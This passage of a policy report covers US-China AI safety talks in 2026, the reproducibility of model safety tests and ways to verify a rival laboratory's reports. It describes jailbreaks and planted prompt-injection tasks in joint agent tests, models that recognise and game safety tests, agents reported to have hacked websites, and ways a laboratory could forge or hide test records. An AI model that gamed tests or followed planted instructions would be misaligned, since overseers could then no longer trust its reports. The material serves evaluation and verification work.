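| 10% | 40 + 16 = 56 | 720 + 8 = 728 | 56/784 = 7.1% |
| 50% | 40 + 80 = 120 | 720 + 40 = 760 | 120/880 = 13.6% |
| 100% | 40 + 160 = 200 | 720 + 80 = 800 | 200/1,000 = 20% |

If observers at the laboratory reduce the share of bad results that are hidden from half to a tenth, a clean report lowers the chance of danger to 7.1% instead of 13.6%, even though the test itself is no better.

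The reliability of a clean report depends on both the laboratory's honesty and the quality of the test. With this test, 5.3% of the models that a perfectly honest laboratory reports clean are still dangerous, because the test misses 40 dangerous models. If a better test caught all 200 dangerous models and flagged no safe ones, but the laboratory hid half the bad results, 100 of the 900 models reported clean would be dangerous. That is 11.1%, about twice the share with the mediocre test and honest reporting. Where hiding is common, governments should spend on observers before they spend on better tests.

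Officials will rarely know how much a laboratory hides, and their suspicion has the same effect on the figures as real cheating. If they think the laboratory is equally likely to hide nothing or everything, they also arrive at 13.6%. A completely honest laboratory then gets less than half the credit it has earned, so it has its own reasons to want observers.

Bad news is easier to believe than good news, because few laboratories would invent a failure. Of the 240 models that the test flags, 160 are dangerous, so an admitted failure raises the chance of danger to 67%. That figure stays the same even if the laboratory hides half its failures, as long as its choice of which to hide does not depend on how dangerous the models really are. OpenAI's 2026 admission that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, was credible because it was embarrassing.

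The table also assumes that a laboratory can report a failure as a clean result. If outsiders could detect a forged result, a laboratory could hide a failure only by staying silent. Clean reports would keep their full value, and a missing report would suggest a failure. This works only if both governments know which models exist and when each report is due.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

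For comparison, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. Neither side offered a way to check the promise, but it was still fairly credible because no leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war.

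During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state" actors such as criminals. He also said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If Bessent was right, that interest could fade as China caught up.

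On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a looser arrangement than a protocol. Even this was not yet formal, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

The US-China AI dialogue took shape in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

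Before meeting Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later at the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi sounded much more worried about AI than Trump's account of China's position had suggested.

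The written results were modest, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed them. The two countries would create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compared the Chinese foreign ministry's account with the White House's and found them similar except in vocabulary. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry still used "AI". The wording change is trivial, but it is one of the few summit commitments that anyone can check, and Beijing's own text does not support the American account.

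Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Without domestic reporting rules, a government might have no information to share. Triolo also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff.

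The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported that the September talks ran short of time and left specific problems for November. It listed a shared definition of "major risk" as one task. It also argued that verbal promises were not enough and that the incident channel needed rules on what to report, how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A penalty for failing to report is the element most likely to make the channel credible, since it would constrain both governments, but neither has announced one.

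The value of the channel depends on what is sent through it. Suppose AI agents from one country break into the other's power grid. The researcher Christopher LaRoche observed of such a case that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so a denial alone gives the other side little reason to believe it. An early confession is much more believable. If Washington tells Beijing, before Beijing has noticed, that an American company's agent has escaped and is heading for Chinese networks, it admits a failure and gives up any advantage of surprise.

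Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the system would not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. That is right for accidents that both governments want to stop, but each must also answer when the other calls. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

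On 10 November the US Treasury released the text of a speech by Bessent to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most specific official statement on testing in the year's diplomacy, but it was only an expectation about methods and did not commit either government to share test results or accept the other's.

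Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's wording does not confirm a military commitment, but it does not contradict Bessent's account either, since leaders can agree on things they leave out of a communiqué.

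Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives a third version, in which no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that chose and attacked one small target by itself would violate the first version but might comply with the others. Without a written text, neither government could show that the other had violated the agreement.

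Each side also has less incentive to keep the promise than in the nuclear case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. American commanders have an obvious interest in speed too. Breaking the promise would therefore look most useful to each side during a war.

Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations, but he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement in the same week that Washington tightened its limits on chips for China.

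It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place, because the two reports cited here show only that it was planned. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had formally confirmed a meeting for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month, so the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen five days earlier did not count as the dialogue. The two governments could settle the question with a one-sentence joint statement giving the date and the names of those who attended, which would at least show that they had kept one promise from September.

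Most of this record is cheap talk by the definitions above. The exception is the incident channel, which both governments announced in writing and have an interest in using for some accidents. None of the year's announcements gives Washington or Beijing much new reason to believe a clean safety report from the other.

### Acting in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes that the United States and China stop seeking binding promises for now and pursue "AI safety in parallel" (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Each government would reduce the risks of its own models because it believes this serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would still talk, share warnings of new threats, and compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities.

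A promise to do what one would do anyway is the easiest kind to believe, because its maker gains nothing by breaking it. MacCarthy and Schonander support using such promises and see the 2024 nuclear statement as a possible model. In their account, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each adhered to it for its own reasons.

Sheehan also thinks that talks can produce useful evidence without trust. The Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take some risk "very seriously", but over many meetings they can learn whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Such expertise is credible evidence because it is difficult to fake in front of experts. However, it shows only that the other side understands the danger, and Sheehan concedes that understanding does not guarantee action. Officials who know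 exactly how a model fails are also well placed to hide the failure.

Some exchanges could help a rival build more capable models as well as safer ones, since a test for a dangerous ability can give clues about how to produce it. Sheehan suggests weighing the two effects. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Where technical details are too risky to share, officials could discuss general approaches to testing. He expects both countries to learn from each other, because American researchers have worked longer on frontier safety, while China has years of experience running mandatory registration and testing.

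Talks may also ease the race a little. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none, and may cut their own to keep up. Even partial information could correct that assumption. The two countries may also be unable to agree on anything more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit was perhaps close to the most they could manage.

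The 2026 dialogue does not fit the proposal well, however. Sheehan warns against using the talks to trade Chinese safety measures for chips, because half-hearted measures adopted as concessions will not make models safe. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep trade and technology controls out of the talks for similar reasons. Yet the two governments put the dialogue under their trade consultations and assigned it to their chief economic negotiators.

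Who attends the talks also matters. At the first formal AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They recommend sending senior officials with specialists who know how to test a model.

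Others want the talks to be more ambitious. McGuire has argued for agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Triolo wants the governments to set "red lines" for matters such as cyber operations and biological risks. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that such limits may come later, after smaller exchanges have restored a minimum of trust. That may be the right order for diplomacy, but models could become dangerous before that trust is restored.

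The more basic problem with acting in parallel is that self-interested governments do too little safety work when part of the harm falls abroad. Suppose a round of testing costs a country 10 units and prevents 8 units of harm at home and 8 in the rival country. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens will not test, because it would lose 2 units. If both governments tested, each would spend 10 units and avoid 16 units of harm, a net gain of 6. To get there, each needs a promise of the form "we will if you will", which acting in parallel excludes by design.

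A pathogen designed with a model's help could harm people in both states. A model that gives bad medical advice mostly harms the people who use it, so each government already has a reason to deal with it alone. Parallel action, in which each state regulates its own models, therefore works better for domestic risks than for shared ones, where the rival's conduct matters.

Sheehan's approach is also a poor substitute for recognizing each other's tests, since neither government would drop a test of its own. Shared methods could improve the tests themselves, but this would help little if reporting stays doubtful. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 80% to 95%, with half of bad results still hidden, would lower the chance that a "clean" model is dangerous only from 13.6% to 12.1%. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach may be insufficient, and treats binding agreements as a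 bonus that might come later. The exchanges he proposes would give each government a better idea of what to ask about the other's tests, but no way to check the answers.

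## Whether an AI safety test means the same thing in two countries

Nobody knows what share of dangerous frontier AI models a laboratory's test would catch, though the earlier example assumed 80%. Two honest laboratories can also test the same model for the same danger and get different results, which is a problem if one is in Beijing and the other in Washington.

A test is valid if it measures the danger it is meant to measure. It is reproducible if another laboratory that follows the same method gets the same result, within a stated margin of error. Whether a laboratory reports its results honestly is a separate question. For example, every laboratory might get the same score from a model on a multiple-choice exam about viruses and report it truthfully, yet the score would be a poor guide to whether the model could help an amateur grow a virus. A trial in which amateurs attempted the work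 with the model's help would be more valid but harder to reproduce, because its result would depend on which amateurs the testers recruited.

Poor reproducibility also makes it hard to tell cheating from honest variation. If honest repeats of a test commonly differ by ten points, a laboratory can misreport its result by ten points with little risk of being caught, and a rival can accuse an honest laboratory of doing the same.

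### Why a crash test is easier

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, compares AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a shared definition of a car (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). In a crash test, the regulator fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummies, and the car behaves the same way whoever is watching. Many AI tests exist, but their results depend on choices that a crash tester doesn't have to make.

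Testers choose how to word the prompt, which can affect a model's score. When the American testing centre then called CAISI examined the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it used a short instruction from the developer, Z.ai, on how to lay out answers to mathematics problems. The instruction contained no mathematics, but scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers also choose the software that lets a model run programs and correct its mistakes, and they limit how many tokens, or chunks of text, it may read and write. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks this is probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits.

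A model's name is not enough to identify exactly what was tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Language can make an even bigger difference. In November 2025 CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so a laboratory that tested only in English would have missed most of this behavior.

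Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out an ability, is probably the hardest thing to standardise. A pass may show only that the testers failed to find an ability that the model has. In July 2026, British and American testers at UK AISI and CAISI gave Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, and reported that it completed the attack once. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, a laboratory that stopped after five attempts would have a 59% chance of seeing no success, and could then truthfully report that the model had failed every time. It would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

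Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that recent Chinese and American models also recognise more often that someone is testing them.

### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has worked on these problems since its ten members set it up in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founder and was still not listed as a member in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published in December 2025. The same announcement renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the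 American centre's had six months earlier. It describes the work better, since the members compare methods and do not certify models.

By July 2025 the network had run three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The United States is a member of the network but does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise.

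*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint testing exercise. The UK led a strand on cyberattacks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English and Mandarin Chinese. One agent ran on a large closed model, "Model A", and the other on a smaller open-weight model, "Model B". Some tasks asked openly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that left room for a careless mistake, such as posting a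 password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

Human markers judged each attempt. Model A passed between 33% and 57% of its tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 46% is about 8 points either way, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. Each reported result came from a single run.

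The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. On the tasks that invited a careless mistake, an agent could fail because it couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in some failure of execution. A government that used Model B's 23% to judge how dangerous the model was would partly be measuring its competence.

Two other models also marked the attempts. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than the human markers. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same marking model, each in its own language, it might be too lenient in one language and too strict in the other. The human markers sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance on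 whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous.

The exercise is weaker evidence on reproducibility. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests itself and sent the records to the other members for marking, so most of them repeated only the marking. France tried a different model and different instructions for the judges. South Korea varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect. Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested, so a laboratory outside the network could not repeat the work.

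Members have since agreed on some general practices, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, and publish their methods and reasons so that others can repeat the test. They should match their elicitation to the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its performance in normal use. They should check the records for faults, report each test separately, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They should also make the headline findings clear to non-specialists.

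All of this is sensible, but two laboratories could follow it and still disagree about a model, because it sets no prompts, budgets or number of attempts. The members also have not agreed whether a test should start from a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without one it is hard to say whether a test is valid, since a government cannot work out from a score on a hacking exercise alone how much danger its hospitals are in. The members are also undecided about which measurements deserve scarce money, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. The most important open question between rivals is how much to disclose when a detailed method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, and the ten members have not settled it even though they are on friendly terms.

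### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has already tested Chinese models without an agreed method. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some of them private. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow planted malicious instructions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

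The gaps in security are too large for prompt wording to explain. The finding about narratives may well be accurate, but like the political parts of China's own assessments, it has little to do with cyber or biological danger.

The presentation of the evaluation would have given DeepSeek good reason to distrust even sound results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a Republican congressman who hoped it would win support for a bill against DeepSeek on government devices.

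CAISI's method was better documented in spring 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those where DeepSeek did badly. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, to rule out mistakes in its set-up. CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 was level with American models that were two months old, according to DeepSeek's own results.

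Both sets of scores may be accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test, DeepSeek's V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. V4's training data may have included the public questions or very similar ones, or PortBench may test something that V4 is bad at. DeepSeek can't find out which because it can't see PortBench.

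To combine such scores into one number, CAISI borrows item response theory from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 received 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

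The formula treats ability as a single quantity, but V4 was close to the best American models in mathematics and far behind in programming. V4's overall score therefore depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, which is reasonable, but other weights would have made the lag longer or shorter than eight months.

Other evaluators get different answers. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that an index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap where CAISI's chart showed a widening one. Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that published estimates of the lag ranged from three to nine months. Artificial Analysis had changed its method by then. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap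 with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure and a lag of eight months could both be right, since one measures performance and the other measures time.

The suspicion of bias is fair, but CAISI also published favorable results that a body seeking only to discredit Chinese models would have left out. It found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

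CAISI's comparison of safeguards is easier to fault. For the security and safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 report, it ran the American models with the protections their developers add for the public, including separate filters, but ran the Chinese models without any. Its reason was that people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves get no added filter. The comparison fairly shows what a criminal could obtain, but not which developer trains its models to be safer. Users of Z.ai's own service may also see different behaviour.

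The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 is unusual because two governments endorsed a single result. The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests the two governments' institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is therefore based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. Because close allies ran the test together, it is not an example of one country recognising another's test.

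The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results also appeared in July, so the reported June order against publishing capability reports evidently did not stop those on Chinese models. To officials in Beijing, that must look more like an assessment of competitors than safety work.

### What the tested side might accept

Beijing has answered these tests indirectly, if at all. After Kimi K3 came out, American officials accused Moonshot of "distillation", or training a model on another model's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry rejected that charge in a statement translated by CSET (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*), but the charge was about copying, not hacking scores. China is also building its own state-led safety benchmark, which covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).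 Results would be even harder to compare if the two countries' benchmarks measured different things.

Moonshot took a more practical step in October, when it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open-weight model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware a week before Moonshot's announcement. That proposal explains the timing at least as well as the foreign test in July, so the test may not have prompted the change.

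A Chinese developer could accept an American result most easily if it could repeat the test. Moonshot can run ExploitBench on Kimi K3, but it can't repeat the tests of American models, because the testers ran those with system-level safeguards switched off. Washington would therefore do better to ask for agreement only about the Chinese model. The ranking doesn't matter for safety, because a model that can sometimes complete an attack on a weakly defended company network is dangerous whether or not an American model does it more often.

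Private tests are a harder problem because the tested side cannot reproduce them. But governments have a good reason to keep the questions secret, since developers' models learn widely distributed tests, as an executive at Scale AI argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A NIST programme launched in July 2026 suggests a partial solution. Outside organisations contribute datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models without letting the data into training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Beijing is unlikely to trust NIST to hold the questions, but the two countries could each write half of a test and publish both halves after using them. If a Chinese model did much worse on the American half, the two sides could then argue about specific questions.

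The tested developer should also see the draft and the records before publication, and its reply should be printed with the result. The 1998 trade agreement similarly let a laboratory answer objections to its competence. The testing body should publish its findings without a minister's statement claiming victory alongside them.

### What a usable report would contain

A group in a NIST consortium is working on standard templates for documenting AI tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. A template for domestic use could leave out things that every American tester knows but a foreign government would need to be told.

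| What the report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The danger, how the tested ability could cause it, and what result counts as failing | A score on a science exam passes for a measure of biological danger |
| The exact model version, its numerical precision, who hosted it and which safeguards were on | Two laboratories test different things under one name |
| The prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and hours spent on elicitation | A pass reflects a lack of effort |
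| The languages used | A model looks safe in English and behaves differently in Chinese |
| Which tasks were public or private, with samples, and whether the testers chose them in advance | The testers pick tasks that suit their government, or the model has already seen them |
| Who or what marked the answers, and how often human markers disagreed | A lenient marking model hides failures |
| The result of every run, with margins of error | One lucky or unlucky run decides the matter |
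| Planned tests that the laboratory did not run, and why | A gap in the testing looks like a clean result |
| Who ran and paid for the work, and the developer's reply | The reader cannot judge the testers' interests |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report already gives much of this, including the software, the budgets and the form of the model, but not the private questions. Any report that goes to a rival should leave out some details. A prompt that got a model to give working instructions for making a pathogen is dangerous in itself, so the laboratory could describe it only in general terms. It could then add a harmless test, run with the same model and settings, for the foreign government to repeat. A matching score would be evidence that the laboratory set up and ran the model properly, but not that the developer deployed the same model.

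## Checking a rival's claims without exposing its secrets

A laboratory can lie even in a thorough safety report. Verification means the procedures one party uses to check whether another party's claim is true or whether that party has kept its commitment. This usually involves looking for violations, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

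If a Chinese laboratory reports that its new model passed a safety test, American officials need to know four things:

- Did the laboratory deploy the same model that it tested?
- Did it run the test as it described?
- Did it withhold any bad result?
- Does it have models that it has not declared?

A dishonest laboratory needs only one kind of violation to go undetected. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a rational cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a swapped model but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden one, the laboratory will hide the model, and the inspectors will have only a 10% chance of catching the violation.

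Giving a rival a copy of a model to check also lets the rival use it, because a model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run it. The testers also need to keep their test questions secret.

### Fingerprints, enclaves and sealed rooms

A government can check that two model files are identical without seeing either. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file. The laboratory sends Washington the fingerprint of its weights before the test, and the testers compute the fingerprint of the file they test. After the release, someone computes the fingerprint of the file on the servers the public uses, and all three should match.

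The mathematics is reliable, but the last step depends on who has access to the servers. A laboratory could show inspectors a machine running the approved file while other machines ran something else. Innocent changes also break the match, so the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested would have a different fingerprint from the original. Filters and standing instructions also affect how a model behaves, so the weights are only part of what users encounter.

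Cloud companies already sell a partial solution. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a model inside a protected environment and publishes a policy that outsiders can verify. The policy lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

Engineers call such a protected environment a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Before a test, both sides inspect the program that will run it. The laboratory then supplies its model's weights and the testers supply their questions, both in encrypted form. The hardware lets only the approved program decrypt them, and signs the result to prove which program produced it. Neither side sees what the other supplied. A private American test such as PortBench could in principle run on an unreleased Chinese model this way. Baker and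 colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried the method in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

Enclaves slow computation only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown on Nvidia's chips at under 7% for a small language model and close to zero for a larger one. It is less clear whether a rival could trust them. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), cheating is still possible, but it would require the company operating the computer and the chip's maker to collude. A business renting a cloud server can usually accept that risk. The risk is much more serious between rival states, because Beijing could order a Chinese cloud company and Huawei to work together, and Chinese officials would suspect Washington of doing the same with Microsoft and Nvidia.

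Existing enclaves may fail even without collusion. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to break them, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates enclaves as needing research before governments could use them to check AI work, partly because Nvidia's version did not cover jobs spread over several chips, as frontier training always is. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove this limit, so it may already be gone.

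A sealed room reduces the dependence on chips. In the design that Baker and colleagues call a "trusted cluster", the checking state supplies, guards and operates a small group of computers, so it knows the test runs properly. The tested state controls the room around them. It supervises the operators, searches them when they leave, blocks radio signals, and limits what information gets out, perhaps to "pass" or "fail". Each government relies mainly on its own guards and equipment.

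Human testers in such a room would remember some of what they saw. An AI system could do the tests instead, and the two governments could then wipe its memory, although Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough. Both governments would also have to trust the AI tester, which is a model that somebody trained.

### Rechecking the log at random

Rerunning all of a laboratory's work would cost as much as the original, so proposals for checking it rely on sampling. The procedure has four steps:

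1. The laboratory divides its work into segments and saves the inputs, code and result of each. It sends the other government a fingerprint of every record, after which it cannot alter a record unnoticed.
2. The two governments choose some segments at random.
3. The laboratory brings those records to a secure facility, where the testers run the segments again.
4. The testers compare their results with the recorded ones.

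Neither side should control the random choice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital coin flip for a related purpose. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and a computer combines them. Neither can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number.

Suppose 1% of the logged segments are false. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 100 checks all miss is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the testers have a 63% chance of finding at least one false segment. With 300 checks the chance rises to 95%. In general, if a share *p* of the segments is false and the testers check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

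1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

Three hundred checks work about as well on a log of ten million segments as on one of a hundred thousand, so sampling takes little extra effort for a large laboratory. The table assumes that testers recognise every false segment they rerun. But hardware can make honest reruns differ slightly from the original, so a careful forgery could pass as normal variation. If testers recognised only 80% of the false segments, 300 checks would succeed 91% of the time instead of 95%.

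Random sampling can expose widespread fraud, but it will probably miss a single important lie. If a laboratory falsified one of 100,000 segments, and that segment was the record of a failed pathogen test, 300 random checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The testers should therefore recheck every segment that records a safety test and sample only the rest.

A laboratory could also splice together pieces of two different training runs. Each piece would be genuine and pass a recheck, and random checks would seldom land on the false joins. Baker and colleagues recommend adding cheap tests of every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights, but acknowledge that researchers have tried such defences in only a few experiments. Testers also have to examine the code, because if the declared program secretly switches to a safer model whenever someone asks about a dangerous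 subject, an exact rerun will reproduce the switch.

Rechecking also confirms only that the laboratory did the work it recorded. It does not show whether the tests were good, and it misses any work the laboratory never logged, because the sample includes only logged work.

### Finding withheld results

To withhold a bad result, a laboratory must leave the test out of its log. Running the test still uses chips, so a foreign government could look for computing work that the log doesn't explain.

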